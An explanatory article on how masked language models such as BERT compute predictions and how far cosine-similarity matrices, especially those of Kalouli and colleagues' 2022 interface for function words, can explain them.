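# Cosine-similarity matrices as explanations of masked language model predictions

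## How a masked language model predicts a hidden word

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts missing words from the words on both sides of the gap. Given the sentence "All insects have [MASK]", where [MASK] marks the missing word, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. To understand why one word got a higher probability than another, researchers sometimes draw a similarity matrix, a coloured table with a row for each predicted word and a column for each context word (any visible word in the sentence). The colour of each cell shows how closely two vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, point in the same direction. How much this table can explain depends on how the model computes the probabilities from the sentence.

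In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) ran the insect sentence through BERT, the best-known masked language model. The ten most probable words for it and for its counterpart, "No insect has [MASK]", included names of body parts, but also *nothing*, *died* and *eaten*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced the model in *BERT*, which describes a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large version with 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

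Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, that masked models are still used, mostly to label and classify text rather than write it. Newer masked models include ModernBERT, from 2024, and the Ettin series, from 2026. Diffusion language models, however, write text by starting with a row of masks and filling it in over several passes.

### Training on blanks

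BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model predicts the original token in all three cases. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because [MASK] never appears in the text later used to adapt the model to other tasks.

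The penalty for each chosen token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the original token. Suppose the training text read "All insects have legs". If the model gave *legs* a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69; at 0.05 it would be 3.0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. This favours the word that appeared in the text, whether or not the sentence was true. The penalty contains no term for how similar that word is to its neighbours.

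### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, while a rarer word such as *exoskeleton* may be split into several. Each [MASK] stands for one token, so it cannot stand for a word that the tokenizer splits. BERT also adds a classification token at the start and a separator at the end. Including these, the insect sentence has six tokens, and [MASK] is the fifth.

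Each token in the vocabulary has an input embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. In BERT base it has 768 numbers. The vector for *insects* is the same in every sentence. BERT adds to it a vector for the token's position and another for its segment, which tells apart the two halves of the input when it contains a pair of sentences. (Devlin and colleagues use "input embedding" for the whole sum, but only the looked-up vector belongs to the word as such.)

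[MASK] has its own vector in the table, which is the same whatever word is missing. The fifth position therefore holds no information about insects before the first layer.

### What a layer does

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer takes in six hidden states for the insect sentence and outputs six new ones. Attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In *Transformers* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. Any information from *insects* that affects the prediction must therefore reach the [MASK] position through attention, either directly or by way of another token.

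An attention head, the unit that does this work, multiplies every incoming state by three learned matrices. Each token thereby gets three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update [MASK], the head takes the dot product of the [MASK] query with the key of each token, [MASK] included. A dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The head then scales the results and turns them into weights:

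score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of coordinates in a key, 64 in BERT. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With invented scores of 2 for *insects*, 1 for *have* and 0 for the other four tokens, the weights are 0.52 for *insects*, 0.19 for *have* and 0.07 for each of the rest. The head's output for [MASK] is the sum of 52% of the value vector of *insects*, 19% of that of *have* and 7% of each of the other four. From the second layer on, the value vector of *insects* comes from a state that already mixes in the other words, so a large weight on it does not represent the word *insects* alone.

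BERT base runs 12 heads in parallel in every layer, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce 768 numbers. A token in BERT can take in information from both earlier and later tokens, whereas many other language models limit it to earlier ones. So *all*, *insects* and *have* also take in information from [MASK] and from one another.

The layer then adds the attention output to its input vector. Because of this addition, called a residual connection, each layer modifies the vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The feed-forward network expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces the result back to 768. A second residual addition and a second normalization complete the layer.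 BERT normalizes after each addition, following *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer design. Most current models normalize first.

Because of the nonlinear steps, the effect of *insects* on the prediction can depend on whether the sentence begins with *all* or *some*. A word-by-word explanation may therefore have no fixed contribution to assign to *insects*.

### The prediction head

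After the last layer, a final component called the prediction head turns the hidden state of [MASK] into probabilities. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set out the calculation for BERT. With x for the [MASK] state and w for a candidate word, it runs:

x′ = GELU(x W + b)

z = LN(x′)

logit(w) = z · e(w) + b(w)

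p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σᵥ exp(logit(v))

The first line multiplies the [MASK] state by a learned matrix W, adds a bias (a learned constant) and applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function. The second is another layer normalization. The third takes the dot product of the processed state z with e(w), the candidate's output vector, and adds the candidate's own bias. The result is the word's logit, its score before softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. If *legs*, *wings* and *died* were the only candidates and had logits of 9, 8 and 5 (again invented), their probabilities would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

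Jurafsky and Martin give a shorter version for teaching, in which the final hidden state is multiplied directly by the output vectors, without biases. In BERT, the head instead multiplies the output vector of *legs* by a transformed version of the [MASK] state, which may point in quite a different direction from the original state.

One run of the model on the sentence yields one final [MASK] state, and the head scores the entire vocabulary from it. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), a study of how predictions form across layers, describes the head in these terms, as a function from a single final vector to a probability distribution over all tokens. The model does not try out "All insects have legs" and "All insects have died" and compare them. Both words face the same z, and the gap between their logits is

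logit(legs) − logit(died) = z · (e(legs) − e(died)) + b(legs) − b(died)

The hidden states of *all*, *insects* and *have* are also the same for every candidate. They influenced z, but the formula has no separate term for any of them.

Part of each candidate's logit is the same in every sentence. It comes from the candidate's own bias and from the offset that the layer normalization adds to z. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this offset pushes predictions towards common words. They ran BERT base on 5,000 text sequences with some tokens masked, averaged its predicted probabilities and compared the average with the word frequencies in its training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.20 for the intact model and 0.39 without the offset. Removing either of the head's other two biases raised it only to 0.22 and 0.23. A word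 can therefore get some of its probability from being common, whatever the context words are.

### Three vectors for one word

Researchers in this field use the word "embedding" loosely, and a masked language model can have three different vectors for the same word. *Towards Multi-Sense Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Embeddings* (2021) distinguishes them in its account of how language models predict words.

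| Vector | Where it comes from | Changes with the sentence? | For *legs* in "All insects have [MASK]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | The table at the start of the model | No | Exists, but *legs* is not in the input |
| Hidden state | One layer, at one position | Yes | Does not exist |
| Output vector | The table in the prediction head | No | Gives *legs* its logit |

BERT uses the same table for input embeddings and output vectors, so *legs* is represented by the same 768 numbers in both roles. Each visible word also has a hidden state, which is new at each layer and depends on the surrounding words. For example, *have* expresses possession in "All insects have legs" but is an auxiliary verb in "All insects have died". Its input embedding is the same in both sentences, but its hidden states can differ.

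*Legs* gets a hidden state only if someone replaces [MASK] with it and runs the model again on the completed sentence, after the prediction. Anyone comparing *legs* with *insects* therefore has to choose between vectors from the calculation that produced the prediction and vectors from this later run.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two word vectors is by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

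cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles both the dot product, to 48, and the length of b, to 10, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The cosine depends only on the directions of the vectors. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

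In *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent a word by how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near it in Wikipedia. This gives (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*. The cosine between *information* and *digital* is 0.996, and between *information* and *cherry* it is 0.018. Jurafsky and Martin prefer the cosine to the dot product because frequent words have longer count vectors, so the dot product would make them look similar to everything.

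The 768 coordinates of a BERT hidden state have no labelled meanings, unlike those in the count example, where a reader can see why *digital* lies close to *information*. Hidden states are also not evenly spread around zero, so a cosine of 0.5, for example, means little without a baseline. BERT's prediction head uses dot products, which depend on vector length, so a candidate with a longer output vector can beat one whose output vector has a higher cosine with z.

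### Explanations and reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often conflate. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions using this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

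A similarity matrix invites the same confusion between plausibility and faithfulness. A dark cell where the row for *legs* meets the column for *insects* looks plausible to anyone who knows that insects have legs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They treat a coloured map of the input as a claim about which parts mattered, which researchers can test by erasing those parts. They also doubt that any explanation of such a model will be completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

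Explanations can also be judged by a standard other than faithfulness. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation successful if the understanding a person takes from it stays consistent with further observation of the system. By this standard, faithfulness helps but is not required. For a similarity matrix, the two standards lead to much the same experiment. Someone who concludes from a dark cell that *insects* led to *legs* will expect *legs* to become less probable when *insects* is removed, and the model's output can show that it doesn't.

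A reason for a prediction, in the sense that such an experiment can check, is a context word whose absence or change would have altered the probability of the predicted word. If someone swaps *insects* for *cars*, the effect on *legs* is

p(legs | All insects have [MASK]) − p(legs | All cars have [MASK])

The size of the effect depends on the replacement. *Spiders* might barely change the probability of *legs*, but *cars* would probably change it more. Jacovi and colleagues also describe causes by what would have been different under an intervention, and call the alternative the "contrast case". The effect also depends on the predicted word. *All* could matter a lot for *died* and hardly at all for *legs*, although both get their scores from the same [MASK] state. But because the probabilities add up to 1, a change that raises the probability of *died* must lower the total probability of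 the other words, so *legs* may become less probable even if its logit stays the same.

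## How the similarity matrix is built

The defining example of a similarity matrix comes from a web interface that Kalouli and colleagues published in 2022. They built it to study function words, such as *not*, *or* and *all*, which have little meaning of their own but can change whether a sentence is true. The interface lists a model's ten most probable words for a blank and colours the rest of the sentence by its similarity to each of them. Kalouli and colleagues describe most steps of the construction, but they do not specify which vector represents the predicted word, and the meaning of the colours depends on that choice.

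### The recipe

The input is a sentence with one masked word. Kalouli and colleagues generated two sets of these sentences from templates. One set has 1,272 pairs of sentences that differ in a function word and should get different answers, such as "All shoes have [MASK]" and "Some shoes have [MASK]". The other has 2,780 sentences, each with a list of forbidden words that would make it false. For "A guitar does not have [MASK]", the forbidden word is *strings*.

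The study used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. ALBERT is smaller and reuses one set of parameters in all its layers. The study extracted each model's predictions, its attention weights and its vector for every word.

The vectors come from layer 11 of 12. Earlier studies had found that the higher layers of such models mostly capture meaning, but that the last layer is so close to the model's training task that its vectors are less suitable for comparing words. If the tokenizer splits a word, the word's vector is the average of the vectors of its pieces. The next step is to compute the cosine between the vector of the predicted word and the vector of each other word in the sentence. "All insects have [MASK]" has three words besides the mask, so ten predictions give thirty cosines.

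The interface shows each prediction in its own row, with a horizontal bar for its probability on the left, then a coloured rectangle for each word of the sentence, and the predicted word on the right. Darker rectangles mean higher cosines. For a pair of sentences, the interface places one matrix under the other and uses red for predicted words that appear in both lists. For the other set, red marks the forbidden words.

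Users can also switch the colours to show attention instead of cosine similarity. Kalouli and colleagues averaged the attention weights within each layer. In their published example, each prediction has its own small matrix, with layers as rows and words as columns.

The bar shows the word's probability, which the prediction head computes from the [MASK] state without using the cosines in the coloured cells. An improbable word can therefore have a row of dark cells, and two rows with the same colours can have bars of very different lengths.

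### A matrix worked by hand

Suppose that vectors had two coordinates instead of 768, and that a model had predicted *wings* and *nothing* for the insect sentence. Let the vectors be (0.9, 0.1) for *wings*, (0.2, 0.8) for *nothing*, (0.1, 0.9) for *all* and (0.8, 0.2) for *insects*. All four are invented, and the example leaves out *have*. The cosine between *wings* and *insects* is

(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (√0.82 × √0.68) = 0.74 / 0.747 = 0.99

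The same calculation for the other pairs fills the matrix:

| Predicted word | all | insects |
|---|---|---|
| wings | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| nothing | 0.99 | 0.47 |

On screen, the row for *wings* would be pale under *all* and dark under *insects*, and the row for *nothing* would be dark under *all* and medium under *insects*. The published matrix for this sentence has a similar contrast in its first column, *all*, which is white for body parts but coloured for words such as *nothing* and *died*.

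The example takes for granted that *wings* has a vector, although the word is not in the input when the model predicts it.

### Which vector stands for the predicted word

Kalouli and colleagues refer only to "the embedding vector of the predicted word". They also write that they put their sentences into the models and extracted the predictions, the attention weights and the word vectors. Taken literally, this describes a single run on the masked sentence. The only hidden state at the predicted word's position would then be the one for [MASK].

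The vector used for each row must depend on the predicted word, because the rows differ in the published matrix for the insect sentence. All ten predictions share one [MASK] state, so using that state for every row would make all ten rows identical. In the small example, if the [MASK] state were (0.6, 0.5), the rows for *wings* and *nothing* would both contain 0.72 for *all* and 0.90 for *insects*.

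At least four other choices would make the rows differ:

| Choice | Vector for *wings* | Vectors for *all*, *insects*, *have* | Extra runs for ten predictions | What a cell compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] state | None of its own; the hidden state of [MASK] | Hidden states from the same run | None | The state behind all the predictions with a context word |
| Completed sentence | Its hidden state in "All insects have wings" | Hidden states from that same completed sentence | Ten | Two words that have both taken in information from each other |
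| Input embeddings | Its entry in the input table | Their entries in the input table | None | Two words regardless of the sentence |
| Output vector | Its entry in the prediction head's table | Hidden states from the masked sentence | None | The vector that scores a candidate with a context word |
| Word on its own | Its hidden state when the model gets only this word | Hidden states from the masked sentence | Ten | A word without context with a word in context |

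The vectors most likely come from putting each predicted word into the sentence and running the model again. Kalouli and colleagues took them from layer 11, which rules out the tables at the start and end of the model, whose entries belong to no layer. They also computed the attention from the predicted word to the other words and plotted it separately for each of two predictions. A word has attention weights only if it is in the input. Both details are consistent with this procedure, but neither proves that it was used.

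The paper does not state this choice, and its appendix contains only sample sentences. A later account of the same matrix, *WEC-Explainer* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2023), does not settle it either. It describes extracting the ten most likely predictions and computing "their embedding similarity" to the other words. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also run models on a single word between the two special tokens, to find out what its vector contains without context. They do not connect this procedure with the matrix, but it would also produce layer-11 vectors.

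If the vectors do come from completed sentences, the cell for a predicted word w and a context word c is

cell(w, c) = cos(h(w, s_w), h(c, s_w))

Here s_w is the sentence with w in place of [MASK], and h(c, s_w) is the layer-11 hidden state of c in that sentence. Both halves of the formula depend on the predicted word, because attention passes information in both directions. The word *all* therefore has one hidden state in "All insects have wings" and another in "All insects have nothing". The small matrix above does not account for this. If the vector of *all* moved to (0.5, 0.5) in the sentence with *nothing*, the cosine between *nothing* and *all* would drop from 0.99 to 0.86, even if the vector of *nothing* stayed the same. Two cells in the same column therefore compare their predictions with different vectors for the same context word. The model also processes these completed sentences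 after it has made its prediction, which limits what they can explain about it.

Input embeddings avoid the moving column but do not depend on the rest of the sentence. The cosine between *wings* and *insects* would be the same in "All insects have wings", "No insects have wings" and any other text containing both words. One of the published test sentences, "A mom is not a [MASK]", can reveal which kind of matrix was used. It contains *a* twice, and the version of BERT in the study lowercases all text, so both tokens have the same input embedding. In a matrix of input embeddings, their two cells would have the same colour in every row. With hidden states the colours can differ, because the two tokens have different positions and neighbours.

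The output vector has an advantage over the completed sentence because the model uses it to score the candidate, and the context words' hidden states come from the run that produced the prediction. But BERT multiplies the output vector by the processed [MASK] state, while the matrix compares it with the hidden state of *insects* at layer 11, which has yet to go through the last layer. The same direction may mean different things in the two sets of vectors.

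The heading "cosine similarity to the predicted word" could describe five different matrices. Using the [MASK] state produces ten identical rows. Using input embeddings produces a table of word associations that can be computed without running the model on the sentence. Only the completed sentence and the two mixed comparisons produce matrices that both distinguish the candidates and take the context into account.

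### Layers

Hidden states change from layer to layer, and so do their cosines. The tool in *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) searches a collection of sentences for the 50 tokens whose hidden states have the highest cosine with that of a given token. In one example, Hoover et al. masked *escape* in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched the text of *The Wizard of Oz*.

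At the first layer, the tokens closest to [MASK] were mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as *the*, as expected, because the [MASK] vector starts out the same for every missing word. A few verbs appeared at layer 5 and verbs dominated from layer 6, so looking only at the first layer would have missed the connection between the [MASK] state and verbs. At the last layer, the model's candidates included *see*, *hear* and *breathe*.

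The vectors of visible words also change between layers, which is particularly relevant to function words. *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) examines the nearest neighbours of the word *a* at several layers of BERT. In the early layers, function words mostly have other function words as neighbours. By layer 11, the neighbours of *a* include content words from its own sentence. For the same sentence and predictions, the column for *all* could therefore have quite different colours in a matrix drawn from layer 2 than in one drawn from layer 11.

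Kalouli and colleagues must be counting layers from 1, because they chose layer 11 to avoid the last of the twelve layers. Hoover and colleagues count from 0 in their tool, which would make layer 11 the last.

### Word pieces and special tokens

Averaging affects only the context words, because a prediction for a single [MASK] is always one token.

The average of a word's pieces points closer to the piece with the longer vector. Suppose a word has two pieces with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the first piece and 0.45 with the second. If the predicted word pointed in the same direction as the second piece, the matrix would still show only 0.45. Scaling both pieces to the same length before averaging would give a cosine of 0.71 with each. Hoover and colleagues instead kept the pieces separate and gave each one the grammatical labels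 of the whole word. A similarity matrix could also keep the pieces separate, but it would then have columns for word fragments, which readers may find hard to interpret.

BERT's classification token and separator also have hidden states, which the model uses in every layer. The published matrices leave out at least the classification token, since the first cell in each row for the insect sentence belongs to *all* or *no*. Leaving out special tokens makes the matrix easier to read. Hoover and colleagues also removed them from their collection of sentences, so that every search result would be a word that means something to the user. But without the separator, a reader cannot see whether *wings* is closer to it than to any word in the sentence, which would make a dark cell under *insects* less impressive.

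The sample sentences in the appendix end with a full stop, which is also a token and can affect both the predictions and the hidden states of the other words. Kalouli and colleagues found that even an extra space between words could change RoBERTa's predicted words, their order or their probabilities. Reproducing a matrix therefore requires the exact text that went into the model.

### The colour scale

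The last step turns cosines into colours, and the result depends on the colour scale. The small matrix contains the values 0.22, 0.47 and 0.99. If white is 0 and the darkest colour is 1, the cell with 0.22 has a light tint. If the scale instead runs from the lowest to the highest value in the matrix, 0.22 becomes white and 0.47 lies about a third of the way to the darkest colour. On this second scale, a matrix with cosines from 0.91 to 0.99 would also run from white to the darkest colour, even though all its vectors point in nearly the same direction.

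Scaling each row separately would distort comparisons between predictions, because the lowest cells in the *wings* row (0.22) and the *nothing* row (0.47) would both be white.

Kalouli and colleagues do not give the cosine at which a cell turns white, so when they describe a white cell as showing no similarity, its cosine could be 0, slightly above 0 or negative. They mention that RoBERTa and ALBERT generally have higher cosines than BERT and therefore darker matrices. This suggests that the interface uses one scale for all three models, because separate scales would have evened out the difference. Users should not compare shades between models, because a medium cell may be among the highest in a BERT matrix and among the lowest in a RoBERTa matrix.

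The same research group handles the problem differently in LMFingerprints, the tool presented in the 2022 paper of that name. Its main view replaces scores with ranks, drawing a circle for each layer of a model and making the circles largest for the layers with the highest and lowest scores. Ranks allow comparisons between models whose cosines lie in different ranges, but as Sevastjanova and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show how strong a pattern is. A layer can rank first by a margin of 0.001. The tool therefore also offers line charts of the scores. For a similarity matrix, printing the cosine in each cell would be an equally simple solution, since the matrix in the insect example has only thirty cells.

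### Related displays

The similarity matrix is one of several tools that use cosines to visualize hidden states. The tools differ mainly in what they compare each hidden state with.

exBERT, the search tool of Hoover and colleagues, compares the [MASK] state with words in other sentences. It uses the vector that leads to the prediction, so it needs no second run with the predicted word filled in. For the same reason it cannot separate one candidate from another: *see* and *hear* share the same [MASK] state and the same 50 matches. The matches indicate what kind of word the state resembles, for example a verb, and leave open which words in the sentence made it so.

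LMExplorer, the tool described in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021), scores words by self-similarity, a measure from earlier work by Kawin Ethayarajh. Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's hidden states at a given layer, taken across all the sentences where the word occurs. If *insects* had the same hidden state in every sentence, its self-similarity would be 1, and the value is lower the more the state depends on the sentence. The tool flattens the hidden states of each of BERT's 12 layers into a two-dimensional map, links each word's positions from map to map, and colours the words from brown for low scores to green for high ones. In a sample of 800 news sentences, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers. As an alternative to self-similarity, Sevastjanova and colleagues measured a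 word's similarity to a baseline, which could be the word without any context, its vector before the first layer, or its state at some other layer.

The score in LMFingerprints that comes closest to a row of the matrix is intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between a word and the other words in its sentence. In the small example, the row for *wings* averages 0.61 and the row for *nothing* 0.73. Averaging loses the contrast that makes the matrix interesting, that *wings* is close to *insects* and *nothing* is close to *all*. But Sevastjanova and colleagues computed such scores for about 12,000 tokens in each of six models, far more than anyone could inspect cell by cell. They interpret a high score as a sign that a word's vector reflects much of its context.

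*Interactive Visual Investigation of Word Embedding Contextualizations in Large Language Models* (Sevastjanova, 2025) presents the work on function words as one of three visual techniques for exploring word vectors, developed with computational linguists. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025), a more recent tool for comparing layers, addresses the risk that such pictures look more certain than they are. It adds measures of how well a two-dimensional map preserves the original distances, and draws lines between words that are true neighbours in the full space. A similarity matrix doesn't reduce the vectors to two dimensions, but it has no comparable warning about the choice of vector or layer.

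Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed EmbedLens, presented in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, for models that process images as well as text, where each patch of an image enters the language model as a vector. EmbedLens computes the cosine between a patch's hidden vector and the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then returns the closest tokens. They tested it by checking whether the names of the objects in a photograph appeared among the five closest tokens of any patch. In the early and middle layers, EmbedLens worked better than the logit lens, an older method that multiplies the hidden vector by the output vectors.

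If EmbedLens were applied to a masked language model, it would give *wings* and *nothing* different cosines with the same [MASK] state, without a second run. It would give no information about *all* or *insects*, because its list contains vocabulary words in general rather than the words of the sentence. Since BERT uses the same table for input embeddings and output vectors, the cosines would also approximate part of the model's own scoring. They would differ from the logits because EmbedLens does not use the vectors' lengths, the candidates' biases or the transformation in the prediction head.

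*KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) also displays the predictions of masked language models in a heat map, but its cells contain probabilities rather than cosine similarities between vectors. Each row is a predicted word, and each column is a different version of a sentence. A row for *wings* would show the probability the model assigns to the word after "All insects have" and after "All cars have". A dark cell means that the word has a high probability in that sentence.

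## What has been concluded from similarity matrices

From their matrices, Kalouli and colleagues concluded that masked language models ignore function words when the sentence also contains a content word related to the prediction. In "No insect has [MASK]", for example, *insect* would lead the model to body parts, and *no* would have little effect. The study also used the lists of predicted words, without cosines, to count how often the predictions were wrong or contradictory. These counts are good evidence that the models handled function words badly, but the explanation rests on the matrices, which are much weaker evidence.

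### What the predicted words show

The first test used the 1,272 sentence pairs that should get different answers. Of these, 534 differ by a negation, such as *without* in place of *with*, 500 exchange *and* for *or*, and 238 exchange *all* for *no* or *some*. For example, "All insects have wings" and "No insect has wings" cannot both be true if insects exist, so a model that handles the quantifiers correctly should predict different words for the two sentences.

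The second test used the 2,780 sentences with forbidden words. Of these, 187 contain ordinary negation ("A designer does not [MASK]", where *design* is forbidden) and 123 contain *without* ("A bird flies without [MASK]", where *wings* is forbidden). The other 2,470 contain *or*, as in "Mark was born in Athens or in [MASK]", where *Greece* is forbidden. They rely on Hurford's constraint, the linguistic rule that "A or B" sounds odd when A already implies B.

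| Percentage of cases | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same first prediction in both sentences** | | | |
| Negation | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| *and* / *or* | 50 | 61 | 40 |
| Quantifiers | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Average | 41 | 43 | 34 |
| **Forbidden word as first prediction** | | | |
| Ordinary negation | 41 | 14 | 48 |
| *without* | 51 | 38 | 21 |
| *or* | 32 | 6 | 27 |
| Average | 41 | 19 | 32 |

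The averages give each subset the same weight. When subsets are weighted by their number of items, the first predictions match in 44% of pairs for BERT, 47% for ALBERT and 36% for RoBERTa. The share of sentences in which a forbidden word ranks first falls to 33%, 8% and 28% respectively, because sentences with *or* make up most of the second set.

At least one forbidden word appeared among the ten most probable words in 73% of sentences for BERT, 58% for ALBERT and 65% for RoBERTa, again as plain averages. This count is stricter on sentences with more forbidden words. "A mom is not a [MASK]" has twelve, from *mother* to *aunt*, while "A guitar does not have [MASK]" has one.

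A shared prediction is weaker evidence of an error than a forbidden one. "All shoes have laces" contradicts "Some shoes have laces" only if *some* means "some but not all", as Kalouli and colleagues interpret it. "Maria is a mother with a [MASK]" and "Maria is a mother without a [MASK]" could both end in *job*, since Maria is invented and either sentence could appear in a text. "A bird flies without wings" is much harder to defend. But even some forbidden words are possible, since a painter may not paint, as Kalouli and colleagues acknowledge.

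A low error rate can also be misleading. ALBERT ranked forbidden words first less often than the other models did, but it predicted similar words for "All cars have an [MASK]" and "All buildings have an [MASK]". Some of its success may therefore come from predictions that hardly depend on the sentence.

The test pairs extend an experiment in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which added negation to prompts about facts. The large version of BERT gave *fly* a log probability of −0.5 (a probability of about 0.61) after "Birds can" and −0.3 (about 0.74) after "Birds cannot". The model's top prediction was the same with and without negation for 31% of common-sense prompts and 42% of prompts based on quiz-style questions.

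Kassner and Schütze also compared how the model ranked its whole vocabulary for different prompts. The rankings for a prompt and its negation were usually more alike than the rankings for two prompts about different people, such as Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. They concluded that BERT mostly predicts words that occur together with the subject, such as *religious* with *Quran*, and ignores the negation. Kalouli and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion from their matrices, but Kassner and Schütze needed only the predictions.

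BERT can learn negation with the right training. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on invented facts, half of them negated. It correctly filled only about 20% of the blanks in sentences it had not seen. After additional training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified all the unseen sentences correctly.

### What the colours add

Several of the patterns that Kalouli and colleagues describe using matrices are visible in the predictions alone. RoBERTa's predictions for "A cat walks without [MASK]" and "A bear walks without [MASK]" are related to walking, such as *shoes*, and ALBERT gives the same predictions for every sentence with the verb *fly*, whether the subject is a fly, an owl or a bird. Kalouli and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend more on the verb than on the subject. The best evidence is that the predictions stay much the same when the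 subject changes, and a dark matrix cell under *walks* adds little to that comparison. Replacing *cat* with *soldier* would be a better test, since soldiers do wear shoes.

The conclusion about place names relies more on the matrix. For sentences such as "Peter was born in Memphis or in [MASK]", BERT always predicted names, and these had a high cosine similarity with the place already in the sentence. Kalouli and colleagues took this as a sign that the model ignored the remaining context. But "born in" and "or in" also suggest a place, and two place names may have similar vectors because they are the same kind of word. The cell under *Memphis* could be just as dark if the other words had mostly determined the prediction.

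BERT's forbidden first predictions were more often states such as Texas and California than states such as Indiana and Tennessee. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the pairs of cities and states that came up more often were also more common in BERT's training data. This may be right, but this finding too comes from counting predictions.

They also report that predictions are mostly acceptable when all the words in the sentence have about the same similarity to the predicted word, whether high or low. In their view, an even row means that the model used the whole context. They support this with examples but give no count, although the two datasets yield more than 53,000 rows for each model. A simple test would compare the average cosine between *not* and the predicted word in rows for forbidden words with the same average in rows for acceptable ones.

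### The insect example

The main example for the claim that models ignore function words is the insect matrix. The cell under the quantifier (*all* or *no*) is white for body parts but coloured for *nothing*, *died* and *eaten*. Kalouli and colleagues argue that the relation between insects and body parts leads the model to ignore the quantifier. Predictions with no such relation to the subject are more similar to the quantifier.

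The colours could also reflect what kinds of words these are. *Nothing* is a quantifier, so its vector may be close to those of *all* and *no* in any sentence. This would not explain *died* and *eaten*, which are verb forms, but they turn *have* into an auxiliary verb. If the vectors come from completed sentences, this change could affect the vectors of both the predicted word and *all*.

Cosines from unrelated sentences would help decide between these explanations. If *nothing* is as close to *all* in "All the shops had nothing left" as it is in the insect sentence, the coloured cell does little to explain why the model predicted *nothing* for insects. The same comparison for *died* and *eaten* would need sentences with the same grammar but a different subject. Kalouli and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

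White cells also accompany both right and wrong answers. "All insects have legs" is true and "No insect has legs" is false, but the cell under the quantifier is white in both cases. The white cells don't show whether the model ignored both quantifiers and was right about the first sentence by luck, or used *all* without the vector of *legs* becoming similar to that of *all*. Coloured cells don't mark better predictions either, since "All insects have nothing" is a strange sentence.

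The vectors of other words can also contain information about a function word. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained small classifiers to detect whether a sentence contained *not*, using only the hidden state of one other word in it. They chose that word at random, excluding obvious clues such as auxiliary verbs. For the base version of BERT, the classifiers were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about *not* could therefore reach [MASK] through a noun or verb, although the result does not show that the model uses it.

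Even a high cosine between a phrase and its negation is compatible with a clear trace of *not*. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoder of a model that matches images with descriptions. Adding *not* to a concept moved its vector by about 31% of the vector's length, and in a similar direction for different concepts. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is still

1 − 0.31² / 2 = 0.95

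In a matrix shaded from white at 0 to the darkest colour at 1, this cell would be almost as dark as possible. According to the analysis, the encoder represents negation, and the failure arises when the model compares vectors by similarity.

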